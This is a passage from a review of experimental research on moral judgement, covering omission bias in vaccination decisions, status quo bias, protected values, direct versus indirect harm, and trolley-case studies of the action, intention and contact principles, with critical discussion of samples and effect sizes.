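The only feature that clearly made a difference on its own in both experiments was whether the outcome would have happened without the person. The comparison meant to test movement did not isolate it, since some people noted that the shop could discover a mistaken credit more easily than missing cash. When endings differed in many ways at once, as actions and omissions normally do, far more people saw a moral difference. In Experiment 6, for example, 15 of 20 thought it worse to remove the rock than to fail to put one in the car's path. The reasons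 they marked as relevant were movement, the thought that the car would have rolled anyway, and simply not doing anything. In the story about a false report to the police, half of them also marked the presence of another cause.

Bennett's distinction rests entirely on the number of ways to bring about the harm, which hardly mattered to anyone in Experiment 6. He may be right that the distinction has no moral weight, but the participants gave it little weight anyway. They cared about something closer to Foot's idea of letting a sequence run that did not begin with you. The soldier story separates her distinction from the one between action and omission, because stepping away from the antenna is an action that withdraws help the message needed, while blocking the antenna is an omission in which the soldier's own body is the obstacle. About half of the 27 participants judged blocking worse than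 leaving a misdirected antenna alone, and about half judged turning the antenna worse than stepping away.

Spranca and colleagues regard this feature as irrelevant, because the soldier was in fact there and knew what he could do. Defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing would reply that it matters whether you cause a harm or merely fail to prevent it.

### How far the experiments can be trusted

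The six experiments had about 200 participants between them, apparently most of them students at one American university. Such a sample can show that a way of thinking exists, which was the main purpose, but not how common it is elsewhere. (Jamison, Yay and Feldman returned to these scenarios in a replication in 2020.)

Spranca and colleagues also excluded some participants, which affects the percentages. They left out ten people from Experiment 4, some of whom had failed to give reasons or had added their own assumptions. In Experiment 6, they left out 12 of the 32 people, who had judged all the endings equal or given reasons unrelated to the question. The 7 out of 20 who cared whether the harm would have happened without them were therefore 7 out of the 32 who took part.

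Seeing both versions together may have made some people feel they should find a difference and others feel they should be consistent. Having to write reasons probably reduced careless answers, but it also meant that the experiments tested considered judgement, and quick reactions could be different. The objection to the 92% in the shareholder study is weaker here, because people could always rate or rank two endings equally, and many did.

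The small samples cannot easily explain how one-sided the differences were. If people had been answering at random, or looking for any difference to report, some should have judged the omissions worse. In the first three experiments, the counts for the action being worse versus the omission being worse were 37 to 1, 39 to 0, 10 to 0, 5 to 0 and, for the three men at risk, 21 to 0.

Even so, Spranca and colleagues wrote that "most subjects in most experiments did not distinguish omissions and commissions". Experiment 1 is the main exception. The researchers noticed that subjects who judged actions more harshly often started from rules similar to those of subjects who saw no difference. The first group held that lying is wrong, or that people have a right not to be hurt. The second group extended these rules to omissions, reasoning that withholding the truth is a form of lying and that people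 also have a right to some kinds of help. One subject in the second group quoted a Catholic prayer that asks forgiveness for what we have done and for what we have failed to do.

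## Vaccination, the status quo and protected values, 1990 to 2004

A vaccine that prevents a deadly disease but occasionally kills a child gives parents a real choice between a harmful action and a harmful omission. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked how much risk from such a vaccine people would accept to avoid the disease. Many would accept a risk only about half as large as the risk from the disease. Over the next 14 years, researchers argued about what these people were trying to avoid. They might have been avoiding action itself, but vaccinating also changes the status quo, replaces one cause of death with another, may break a rule against killing, and can leave a parent with terrible regrets.

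### Ten deaths from flu

Ritov and Baron asked subjects to imagine a type of flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 young children in their state. A vaccine prevents it completely, but the vaccine's side effects can also kill children, not necessarily the ones who would have died from flu. Subjects saw a list of death rates for vaccinated children, from 0 to 10 in 10,000, and ticked those at which they would vaccinate their own one-year-old. They also ticked the rates at which they would support a law requiring vaccination.

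Someone who only wants to minimise deaths should accept any rate up to 9. In an experiment with about 20 people, the highest rate they would accept averaged 5.5 for their own child and 5.8 for the law.

Suppose a parent would accept a vaccine that kills 5 in 10,000 but refuses one that kills 6. If 10,000 children get the vaccine that kills 6, then 6 of them die, and if none of them get it, 10 die. Refusing costs 4 lives, and it raises the risk to the parent's own child from 0.06% to 0.1%. If the parent is weighing the two kinds of death consistently, each death from the vaccine must count as much as w deaths from flu, where

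5w ≤ 10 and 6w ≥ 10

so w lies between about 1.7 and 2. Some people refused any risk from the vaccine. For someone who turns down even 1 death in 10,000, w must be at least 10.

According to Ritov and Baron, American law made a similar distinction. The Sabin polio vaccine occasionally causes polio, and courts had held its producer liable. The Salk vaccine sometimes fails to prevent polio and was less safe overall, but nobody had sued its producer.

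To test this difference directly, one version of the flu story described a vaccine that killed nobody but sometimes failed, so a vaccinated child could still die of flu. The average limit for the subject's own child rose to 7.1. Ten people accepted more deaths than in the basic version and one accepted fewer, so people minded deaths from side effects more than deaths the vaccine failed to prevent. But the average was still 1.9 short of 9, and a rule against causing death cannot explain that gap, because vaccinating caused no deaths in this version. The gap in the basic version was 3.5, so more than half of the reluctance may have had some other source. Some people may not have wanted to act for a small benefit. Careless answers could also have contributed, since the list stopped at 10 and mistakes would mostly lower the average.

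### A test that nobody can have

Ritov and Baron also found that people became more reluctant when they knew that a piece of information was missing. In another version of the story, any deaths from the vaccine occur among 100 susceptible children in every 10,000, but parents have no access to the test for susceptibility. If the vaccine kills 5 in 10,000, a susceptible child has a 5% risk and the others have none. A parent who cannot find out which group the child belongs to faces a risk of

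1/100 × 5/100 = 5 in 10,000

which is the same as before. Even so, the average limit fell from 5.5 to 4.4, and 12 people became less willing to vaccinate while 2 became more willing. The limit fell to 3.2 when the story explained that susceptibility came from a chemical in the child's body. Knowing that some children were especially susceptible to the flu made no consistent difference.

Parents might have imagined their own child in the risk group. If so, they should have been more worried when the same number of deaths occurred in a smaller group, since each child in it would face a higher risk. An experiment with 40 people found no such difference. Ritov and Baron preferred an explanation that Deborah Frisch and Baron had proposed in 1988, that people who notice they are missing information want to get it before they act. That is usually sensible, but here nobody could get the information,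 and waiting left the child exposed to flu.

Ritov and Baron thought that reluctance to vaccinate was plainly an error, and gave an argument that doesn't rely only on adding up lives. Suppose you can either kill 5 people or let 10 die, with the victims drawn at random from the same population. Everyone is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would want you to act. This makes vaccination a harder case for a follower of Quinn than the footbridge, where the man on the bridge doesn't want to be pushed. A defender of the distinction can reply that people who accept a risk for their own benefit have waived their right against the harm. But a one-year-old cannot waive a right, and a compulsory law also applies to parents who object. In *Do no harm*, Baron (1996) reports that the bias largely disappeared when he asked subjects to consider what the people affected would want.

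### Leaving things as they are

Refusing a vaccine also keeps things as they are, and people often favour what they already have, which economists and psychologists call the status quo bias. For example, people typically demand more money to give up a possession than they would pay to acquire it. In most demonstrations of the bias, however, people could keep the status quo by doing nothing, so they might have been favouring inaction rather than the status quo.

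Ritov and Baron tried to separate omission bias from a preference for the status quo in 1992 by writing stories in which things change unless someone acts. In their study of regret, Frank's investment manager offers to switch his shares unless he objects. Frank doesn't object, so the shares are switched and he loses money. Henry objects to the same kind of offer, keeps his shares and loses the same amount. Of the 20 subjects, 14 usually expected people who objected, like Henry, to feel worse, and 4 usually expected this of people who didn't, like Frank.

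Another experiment gave 50 subjects choices such as one between insurance policies with different terms. They first adjusted one option until it seemed as good as the other, then chose between the two in nine versions that varied which option was the status quo and which required action. When subjects changed their choice because a different option now required action, 72% of the changes favoured inaction. When only the status quo differed, 51% of the changes favoured the status quo, about what chance would produce. Subjects changed their choices in only about a quarter of the comparisons, even though the options were nearly equal in value.

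The status quo did matter when both options required action, with 62% of the changes favouring it. Baron and Ritov later wrote that they had found no such preference, which is hard to reconcile with this figure. They also reported that Schweitzer had found a status quo bias in choices with no option to do nothing. A preference for the status quo therefore seems to exist, but it cannot explain why people favoured inaction when inaction brought change. Nobody suffers harm in a choice between insurance policies, so this experiment concerns a general preference for inaction, not moral judgement.

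### Losses, gains and the reference point

Loss aversion could produce the vaccine result without any rule about actions, as it could in Spranca and colleagues' medical experiment. Someone who treats not vaccinating as the reference point and weighs losses twice as heavily as gains would accept at most 5 deaths from the vaccine to prevent 10 from flu, which is close to the average answer.

Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, point out that this only works if people count deaths from the vaccine separately from deaths from flu. When they had told subjects that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway, reluctance fell sharply, perhaps because the two kinds of death were hard to separate. But reluctance would also fall if people object to killing a child who would otherwise have lived.

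Baron and Ritov tested loss aversion against a rival explanation they called unequal weighting, in which people compare every outcome with the present situation and pay more attention to outcomes of actions than of omissions. If this explanation is right, the bias against action should be stronger when things are getting worse than when they are getting better.

In one experiment, 63 people rated decisions about a pension fund from −100 to 100. Some decisions led to 8% interest when the other option would have paid 9%. If the fund had been paying 7%, so that both options were improvements, people rated switching to the worse fund −7 on average and staying in it 7. If the fund had been paying 10%, so that both options were losses, they rated switching −52 and staying −36. The gap between acting and not acting was 14 points for gains and 16 for losses. Across the experiment, which also included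 decisions about unemployment, 47% of subjects showed a larger bias for losses and 42% for gains. People mainly compared an action with what would have happened otherwise, and judged most harshly the actions that led to the worse of the two outcomes.

Baron and Ritov then returned to vaccination. They told 41 people that flu would kill 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children, and asked how likely they would be to vaccinate their own child at four levels of risk from the vaccine. The table shows how many put their probability of vaccinating below 50%.

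| Deaths from the vaccine, per 10,000 | Probably would not vaccinate (of 41) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 14 |
| 9 | 21 |
| 13 | 31 |

A vaccine half as deadly as the flu deterred about a third of the group, and even one a tenth as deadly deterred 8 people. In the last row, vaccinating is the more dangerous choice, but 5 people would probably still have chosen to vaccinate.

At first, this experiment seemed to support unequal weighting. People were less willing to vaccinate when few children had died of flu in the past year, although the forecast for the coming year was the same. Baron and Ritov repeated the test with 29 people and asked for their reasons. Of the 16 who showed the effect, none gave a reason that fitted unequal weighting, and 6 said they had used past deaths to predict future ones, so they had not fully believed the forecast. Other subjects in these studies may also have refused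 the vaccine because they doubted the numbers, which would not be omission bias.

In a final experiment, 89 people judged decisions about cholesterol medication. In some cases the patient had to choose between the current medicine and a new one, and in others the pharmacy would keep supplying the current medicine unless someone changed the prescription. When doing nothing was possible, 44% rated omissions higher overall and 22% rated actions higher. People had no clear preference for the current medicine when the patient had to choose.

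Most of these results fit what Baron calls the "do no harm" heuristic, a rule against actions that make something worse than it would have been if you had done nothing, even if they bring a larger benefit. Loss aversion with inaction as the reference point leads to many of the same predictions. Baron and Ritov thought it could also explain why people in some of the experiments preferred omissions overall, whether these led to the better or the worse outcome, which the heuristic cannot explain. But they allowed that people might just be giving omissions extra credit. In 1992 they had also suggested that loss aversion might be limited to losses caused by action. If so, loss aversion would only describe the asymmetry, not explain it.

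People also use the heuristic outside medicine. In *Do no harm*, Baron describes asking 44 students about a trade agreement that would eliminate 10,000 American jobs but save 11,000 others, with no other economic effects, and 31% opposed it. In a second questionnaire, 21% of 53 students opposed a similar agreement. One objected, "No, because you still lose 10,000 jobs!"

### Values that people refuse to trade

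Psychologists call a value "protected" if someone thinks that people should never trade it for anything else, however large the benefit. Baron and Mark Spranca proposed in 1997 that such values come from rules about actions, such as "do not destroy a species", rather than from the importance of the outcome. Someone who cared only about how many species survive would destroy one to save two, which this rule forbids.

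If protected values are rules against actions, people who hold them should be especially reluctant to harm the thing they value by acting, even to prevent greater harm to it. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found this correlation in three experiments. In one of their questions, an epidemic will kill 1,000 children, and a vaccine would save them but kill 100 others. People who held a protected value for human life were more reluctant to vaccinate, and a few people would have refused even if the vaccine killed only one child.

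In their 2009 review, *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, Baron and Ritov give a reason to expect absolute rules to be mostly prohibitions. A person can obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing, but an absolute duty to act, such as a duty to save every life one can, might never end.

In *Protected Values*, Tanner and Medin (2004) found the opposite. They objected that the usual questions were one-sided. When people are asked how much forest they would sacrifice to save 1,000 square miles, any answer below 1,000 counts as omission bias, and only an answer above 1,000 would show a preference for action. They therefore gave 78 students four environmental problems in which acting and not acting had the same expected result, but one was certain and the other a gamble. Students who held many protected values chose to act 66% of the time, compared with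 45% for those who held few. They also cited a duty to act more often when explaining their choices.

The objection to the one-sided question is sound, but the new experiment was not a fair test of the 1999 finding. Tanner and Medin identified protected values by asking whether "people should do this no matter how small the benefits", so people who agreed would be expected to choose the action more often. The actions also mostly prevented harm without causing any, so a rule against harmful action would rarely have applied. When Tanner and Medin used the older method in an unpublished study, they found the same correlation as Ritov and Baron. The two results are consistent if protected values can either forbid or require an action. People with protected values follow the rule they hold, and whether this looks like a bias towards omission or towards action depends on the rule and the question.

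### Friends, strangers and managers

In *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) varied whether the wrongdoer and victim were friends or strangers, and whether the wrongdoer was the victim's superior or equal. Across three experiments, people judged harmful actions worse than harmful omissions, but the difference was smaller when the wrongdoer's role carried more responsibility.

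In one of the stories, someone sells a car without mentioning a possible fault. People thought this was worse if the buyer was a friend, but they thought lying about the fault was almost equally bad whoever the buyer was. They therefore saw less difference between silence and lying when the buyer was a friend.

Haidt and Baron suggest that people judge those in responsible roles more by outcomes, as a utilitarian would judge everyone. But the answers fit a theory of duties just as well. On Foot's view, some duties to help are strict, and a friend's duty to warn may be one. If duties explain the answers, the gap between judgements of acts and omissions should narrow when the duty to help is strong. A utilitarian has to explain why the buyer's loss should matter more when the seller is a friend, for instance by pointing to the damage to the friendship.

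A person's role can also affect how much others blame them, apart from what they cause. In *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility* (Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar, 2018), each of 209 people read one version of a story in which a manager and a technician discuss a cheap spare part that will either harm or help the environment. When the part was harmful and the technician decided to install it, people judged the two about equally responsible for causing the harm but blamed the manager more.

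People may even prefer action when the decision-maker is in a position of responsibility. Ritov and Baron mention a 1989 study they carried out with Hodes, in which people showed the opposite of omission bias in such cases. Tanner and Medin's students also had to imagine having the authority to decide, which may be another reason why so many of them chose to act.

### Where is the omission, and where is the bias?

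By 2003 the vaccine studies had become the best-known evidence that omission bias matters in practice. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argued that these studies had not shown a general reluctance to vaccinate, and that such a reluctance would not necessarily be a bias. In their questionnaires, clear majorities of both 103 students and 192 other adults chose to vaccinate when the risks from the vaccine and the disease were balanced. In two more experiments, they found problems with the earlier measures that could have made most people appear to oppose vaccinating.

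The earlier papers give some support to this criticism. Ritov and Baron wrote in 1990 that most of their subjects showed no bias, but in 1994 they wrote that most had answered "well below 9 per 10,000". The size of the effect also depended heavily on the question. When Ritov and Baron asked 40 people how deadly a flu would have to be before they would use a vaccine that killed 10 in 100,000, the average answer was 2,584 in 100,000. That would make one death from the vaccine count as much as 258 deaths from flu, compared with about 2 in the experiment with the list. A few very large answers could have produced that average, and neither ratio reliably measures how much worse people think it is to kill than to let die.

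Connolly and Reb offered another explanation, based on regret. In their data, people's intentions depended less on a general preference for action or inaction than on how much they expected to regret a bad outcome. Some expected more regret if they vaccinated, and others expected more if they did not. Few people mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices.

Expected regret explains well why people differ, but it does not settle whether their choices are mistaken. Ritov and Baron had already argued in 1990 that it is selfish to base the decision on regret, because the person deciding feels the regret while someone else dies. Regret also explains less about how people judge others. A student who thinks John is worse for recommending the salad dressing than for keeping quiet is not trying to avoid regret of her own. For this reason, *The omission strategy*, a later paper on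 why people prefer harmful omissions, separates these judgements from people's own choices.

Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new data from what they considered better methods, and still found an omission bias. They also tested an idea from Prentice and Koehler's *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making* (2003), that people who seem to favour omissions may be favouring whatever is normal. Doing nothing is the normal choice in many situations, but a parent who turns down a routine vaccine is doing something unusual. Baron and Ritov found a bias towards the normal option, but it was small and could not explain the omission bias.

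Baron and Ritov conceded more about how common the bias is, since people differed a great deal and some were biased towards action. They argued that omission bias would still be worth worrying about if only a substantial minority had it. That is reasonable for vaccination, since a minority of refusals can keep a disease in circulation, but it is a much weaker claim than that people in general prefer harmful omissions. The evidence that the bias affects real decisions is correlational. Baron and Ritov cite a survey by Asch and colleagues in which mothers who showed the bias were more resistant to whooping cough vaccination. *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, a later study of parents, reports that those with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority and expected to feel more to blame for side effects. These correlations might also arise because parents who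 already distrust vaccines answer the test questions in a way that looks like omission bias.

The largest change in Baron and Ritov's position was that they now attributed the bias mostly to the difference between causing harm directly and causing it indirectly, and much less to the difference between acting and not acting. This fits the 1990 flu experiment, where parents had to act to vaccinate in every version but accepted more deaths when the vaccine failed to prevent them than when it caused them. Baron and Goodwin wrote in 2020 that a bias against action was more or less what Ritov and Baron had originally had in mind, but that "it didn't turn out to be that simple".

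## Trolley cases and three principles of harm, 2001 to 2007

Baron had studied direct and indirect harm with Edward Royzman before he and Ritov used the distinction to explain omission bias. In their 2002 work, Royzman and Baron compared pairs of actions that did the same harm and good, so a reluctance to act could not explain a preference for one over the other. In one example, a person in the path of a bullet either causes direct harm by moving someone else in front of him to block it, or indirect harm by jumping aside and leaving someone else exposed.

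*Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (Ziano, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes two more of the cases. In one, X controls the waiting list for liver transplants and wants to break the rules to stop Mr Y, a former alcoholic, from getting the next liver. He can lower Y's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20 points. In the other, a parasite threatens a zoo that keeps the last members of 200 species. The keeper can poison the animals in which the parasite breeds or use a poison that targets the parasite but also kills other animals, and five species die out either way.

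In the zoo case, killing the animals is a means in the first option and a side effect in the second. In the transplant case, by contrast, X wants to harm Y whichever scores he changes, and the resulting order of the list is the same. Someone who thinks it worse to lower Y's score is therefore responding to how X harms Y rather than to his goal.

Across eight such cases, 54 people judged direct harm worse by 0.70 standard deviations. Royzman and Baron also found that omission bias was weaker when the harm was indirect, as expected if directness accounts for part of the bias. Ziano and colleagues preregistered two replications of the transplant and zoo cases, the only two the original article described in full. Among 46 students in Hong Kong, the effects were 0.55 for the transplant and 0.41 for the zoo, although the students' course had taught them about such biases. Among 314 Americans, the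 effects were only 0.24 and 0.36. FORRT's *The Preference for Indirect Harm*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the result as a success, which is accurate for the direction of the effect. But the averages and standard deviations imply that about 55% of the Americans saw no difference between X's two options, about 30% thought it worse to lower Y's score, and about 15% thought it worse to raise everyone else's.

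People who judged an option worse often said that it involved more intent, or was more of an action, and that this was a reason for their judgement. "Direct" may therefore cover several features at once. The distinction between "personal" and "impersonal" dilemmas, which Joshua Greene and colleagues used in a 2001 brain-imaging study, also covers several features. Trolley cases allowed researchers to test these features separately by changing one detail of an accident and keeping the rest the same.

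### Rules that people cannot state

John Mikhail, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, proposed that people judge trolley cases by rules they cannot state. *Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail, 2007) compares these rules to those of language. English speakers can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, but few can give the rule it breaks. Mikhail argues that people are likewise intuitive lawyers who work out the legal structure of an act before they judge it.

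Mikhail thinks that two rules explain a very large class of trolley cases. One is a prohibition of intentional battery, which roughly means harmful contact with someone's body without consent. The other is the principle of double effect, which permits some acts that would otherwise be wrong. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, quote a version from Mikhail's later book that sets four conditions:

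- the person does not directly intend the prohibited act itself
- he directly intends the good effects but not the bad ones
- the good effects outweigh the bad
- no morally better alternative is available

A bystander who turns the trolley onto one workman satisfies all four rules. A man who pushes someone off the footbridge fails the first, because his plan works only if the trolley hits the victim. To apply the rules, people have to work out the agent's plan from the story, including what causes what and which effects he needs to reach his goal. The story need not use the words "means" and "side effect".

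The footbridge and switch cases differ in too many ways to test whether people judge harm used as a means differently from harm as a side effect. Mikhail therefore used Thomson's loop case, where only the body of a man on the side track can stop the trolley. In a matching case, a heavy object behind the man would stop the trolley, so his death is only a side effect. In Mikhail's data, 48% of people thought it permissible to turn the trolley when the man's body was needed to stop it, and 62% when it was not.

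A difference of 14 percentage points fits the proposed rule, but most people must have given, or would have given, the same answer to both cases. Mikhail also suggests that the moral faculty is innate, though he claims only "at least modest support" for this. The trolley results provide little evidence about whether it is innate, since people could also learn to distinguish means from side effects.

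### One scenario, three contrasts

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, extended the method to three principles. The action principle is that harm caused by action is worse than equal harm caused by omission. The intention principle is that harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than equal harm foreseen as a side effect. The contact principle is that harm involving physical contact with the victim is worse than equal harm without contact. They used "principle" to mean only a single factor that consistently changes people's judgements when it varies, and left open which mental process causes the change.

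Four of their scenarios show how the method works. In each, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and if the five live, one man will die.

| Case | What happens | Action or omission | The man's death | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan | He pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge, and the man's body slows the boxcar | Action | Means | No |
| Jeff | A man is about to drop off the footbridge in the same way, and Jeff does not pull the lever that would prevent it | Omission | Means | No |
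| Frank | He pushes a man off the footbridge into the boxcar's path | Action | Means | Yes |
| Dennis | He pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track, and the lever also drops a man in front of it there | Action | Side effect | No |

Each of the other cases differs from Evan's in one of the last three columns. Comparing Evan with Jeff tests the action principle, comparing him with Frank tests the contact principle, and comparing him with Dennis tests the intention principle.

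The Evan and Jeff cases also suit the dispute over doing and allowing harm better than Rachels's Smith and Jones cases, because in the first pair a death saves five people.

The participants were visitors to the Moral Sense Test website. They were 37 years old on average, 58% were men, and a quarter had studied moral philosophy. Most came from the United States, Canada or Britain. They read 30 test scenarios and two control scenarios in two blocks, with the order varied, and rated what the main character did or failed to do on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Cushman and colleagues arranged the test scenarios into 18 pairs, six for each principle, and used some scenarios in more than one pair.

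The researchers kept only people who finished the whole test. They also dropped anyone who answered a scenario in under four seconds, or who approved of five deaths in a control scenario where the five could be saved without harming anyone. That left 332 people.

For the boxcar, people rated Jeff's omission 0.70 points more permissible than Evan's action. They rated Dennis 0.50 points above Evan, and Frank 1.07 points below him. The last two numbers together put Dennis 1.57 points above Frank. Dennis and Frank resemble the bystander at the switch and the man on the footbridge, so this gives a rough breakdown of the most famous contrast in the field. About a third of the difference came from using the man as a means and about two thirds from pushing him. (The breakdown assumes that contact would matter as much if the death were a side effect, and the boxcar set has no case to check that.)

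### What the spread of effects means

In 17 of the 18 pairs, people's ratings differed significantly in the direction the principle predicts, but the size of the difference varied greatly. Cushman and colleagues measured it by d, the average difference between a person's two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For the "pond" pair, for example, the average difference was 1.69 points and the standard deviation was 2.00, so d is about 0.84.

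| Principle | Effect size (d) in each pair | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Action | pond 0.84, car 0.50, boat 0.49, ship 0.41, boxcar 0.34, switch 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Intention | burning 0.70, boxcar 0.29, speedboat 0.25, shark 0.16, switch 0.15, chemical 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Contact | speedboat 0.62, boxcar 0.62, foreseen burning 0.30, intended burning 0.17, aquarium 0.12, rubble 0.07 | 0.32 |

With 332 people, any d above about 0.11 is statistically significant, so the 17 successes do not show that the principles had a strong influence each time. If the differences followed a bell curve, about 80% of people would lean in the predicted direction at a d of 0.84, and about 55% at a d of 0.13. In 15 of the 18 pairs, the average difference was less than one point on the seven-point scale.

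The differences between paired stories vary more within each principle than the average differences vary between principles. In the six action pairs, they ran from 0.26 to 1.69 points, though they should have been similar if people simply subtracted a fixed amount for acting. Either something else in the stories strengthens or weakens the effect, or the stories in some pairs differed in more ways than intended. The average for the intention principle depends especially on the burning pair, without which it falls to 0.20.

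The results still support all three principles better than a single story could, because the same patterns appear in stories about boats, ponds and chemicals as well as trains. The pairs also test the act–omission asymmetry more strictly than most earlier experiments, since the characters' goals match and each harm comes with a benefit. But the scale measured permissibility rather than blame, and the published differences do not show whether people thought a particular act was forbidden or merely less clearly allowed.

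### Who could give a reason

Cushman and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people reason their way to such judgements. Lawrence Kohlberg had assumed in his research on moral development that people judge by the reasons they give. Jonathan Haidt had argued that judgements usually come from intuition and that people find their reasons afterwards. His evidence included people who insisted that sibling incest was wrong but could not say why.

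In the last part of the test, people again saw up to five of the pairs where their ratings had followed the principle. They saw the two stories side by side, with a reminder of which one they had judged more permissible, and explained why they had judged the two differently. Of the 591 explanations, the researchers set aside 65 that were nonsensical or showed a misunderstanding, and coded the other 526. An explanation could fall into more than one category.

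| Explanation | Action | Contact | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient: names a difference that accounts for the ratings | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Failed: names a principle that does not fit the ratings | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Uncertain how to explain the ratings | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denies that there is a moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Appeals to a mistake or to facts not in the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

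Sufficient explanations did not have to mention the principle the researchers had in mind, but 95% did. Two people coded the answers and agreed well on most categories. Their agreement on failed explanations was poor after correcting for chance, so that row is less reliable.

Most people could therefore say that one man acted and the other did not, but few could say that only one had used the victim, even with both stories in front of them. When the stories differed in physical contact, people often saw the difference but then rejected it as a reason for judging the cases differently. One participant wrote that they had been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive" and now found the view hard to justify.

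Cushman and colleagues concluded that the intention principle works mainly by intuition. They thought people probably applied the contact principle intuitively too, then worked out what they had been responding to and rejected it. The action principle is available to conscious reasoning, but people may not have used it consciously when they made their judgements. Someone comparing the two stories could easily notice afterwards that only one man pulled a lever. The researchers acknowledged that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it.

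People could also pass the test without giving a moral justification, because they only had to identify the feature that separated the two stories. Writing that Evan acted and Jeff did not was enough, even without saying why acting should be worse. Cushman and colleagues suggest that people might be as unable to explain that as Haidt's subjects were to explain what was wrong with incest. The 81% therefore does not show that most people have an argument for the distinction, whether Quinn's or another.

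People's inability to explain their judgements is not conclusive either. Everyday English has a familiar contrast between killing and letting die, but no equally familiar one between means and side effects, so people may have had a thought that they could not put into words. Others may have had nothing to explain, because someone who rates two similar stories 3 and 4 on different pages may just be inconsistent. The researchers asked for reasons only when the ratings differed in the predicted direction, and when a principle has a weak effect, more of those differences are accidental.

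Slips cannot easily explain why people did so much better with contact than with intention, because the two principles had similar average effects. The differences between principles also remained when Cushman and colleagues adjusted for the size of the effect in each pair. They also argued that if people who blamed a slip were telling the truth, slips should have been equally common for all three principles. Instead, people blamed a slip or invented facts after 9% of the judgements about intention and contact pairs but 5% of those about action pairs. This argument is weaker, because people with a real reason to give would not need to mention a slip. Slips may account for some of the trouble people had with the intention pairs, and the 32% may understate how many of those who really used the principle could have named it.

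### Denise, Frank, Ned and Oscar

*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) reports a larger study from the same website. About 5,000 people took part between September 2003 and January 2004. The researchers compared only each person's first answer, to prevent one case from influencing the next.

In versions of the switch and footbridge cases, 89% of participants judged it permissible for Denise to turn the train towards one person, and 11% judged it permissible for Frank to shove a man into its path.

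To isolate the effect of using a man as a means, Hauser and colleagues compared another pair of cases, in which Ned and Oscar can each throw a switch that sends a train onto a side track. Ned's train will stop because it hits a heavy man. Oscar's will stop because it hits a heavy object, and a man is standing in front of it. Of respondents, 56% said Ned may throw the switch and 72% said Oscar may. The difference is 16 percentage points, compared with 78 between Denise and Frank. If the effects of the features that separate Denise's case from Frank's add up, using the man as a means accounts for only about a fifth of the difference between them.

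This pair is still good evidence that contact is not the whole explanation, because Ned and Oscar perform the same movement at the same distance. The pattern held in every group large enough to test, including people with and without training in moral philosophy, though all the participants were English-speaking internet users.

Hauser and colleagues then examined the explanations of 597 people who had approved of Denise's act and condemned Frank's. They discarded 267 that were blank or added assumptions, such as that a man's body could not stop a train. Of the other 330 people, 30% gave a sufficient explanation, even though the researchers accepted any factual difference between the cases. Many of those who failed had defended Denise because her act saved more lives and condemned Frank because killing is wrong, without explaining why they applied different rules. Among people who had read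 moral philosophy, 41% gave a sufficient explanation, compared with 27% of everyone else.

There is much less evidence on Ned and Oscar. When people saw both cases in one session, only 5.8% judged them differently. Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote to people who had seen only one of the two and had either condemned Ned's act or approved of Oscar's. An average of 20 weeks later, 207 of them judged the other case, and 68 now approved of Oscar's act but not Ned's. The researchers discarded 45 of the 68 explanations. Only 3 of the remaining 23 were sufficient, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 34%.

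The selection also meant that nobody in this group could have shown the opposite pattern, because each person's first answer had already ruled it out. Anyone who had simply changed their mind about switching trains since their first answer would look like a follower of double effect, and would be unable to explain why Ned was worse than Oscar. The first answers of the full sample are still good evidence that some people distinguish means from side effects, but the 3 out of 23 adds little to the case that they do so unconsciously.

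### The means principle without the push

Later studies did not always find a difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect when nobody touched the victim. Aaron Zimmerman found that 89% of people approved of turning the trolley in both the loop case and the matching case with the heavy object, and Joshua May found 77% for both. Feltz and May therefore combined 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. They included any study that compared the two kinds of harm and asked what a person ought to do, but left out questions about blame or character.

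They analysed different kinds of study separately because their effect sizes are not directly comparable. They also separated studies in which the agent touched the victim only in the "means" version from studies without this difference.

| Type of study | With contact in the means version | Without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Same people rate both versions | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Different people rate each version | 0.99 | 0.41 |

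The effects are in standard deviations. Without contact they were less than half as large but still above zero, with 95% intervals of 0.05 to 0.42 and 0.02 to 0.80. In studies that asked for a yes or no answer, the odds of approving a harm without contact were 2.18 times as high when it was a side effect as when it was a means. Hauser and colleagues' figures for Ned and Oscar give a similar ratio, about 2.0. Feltz and May found no sign that journals had favoured positive results, but the studies' results differed far more than chance would explain.

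The meta-analysis confirmed the intention principle. In pairs without a contact difference, the average effect was 0.28, about the size that Cushman and colleagues had found. The meta-analysis also showed that the gap between 89% and 11% in the switch and footbridge cases was mostly due to something other than double effect. The two null results do not refute the smaller effect. Hauser and colleagues calculated that a study needs about 391 people for a 95% chance of detecting a difference like theirs, and Feltz and May think the studies that failed to find one were probably too small.

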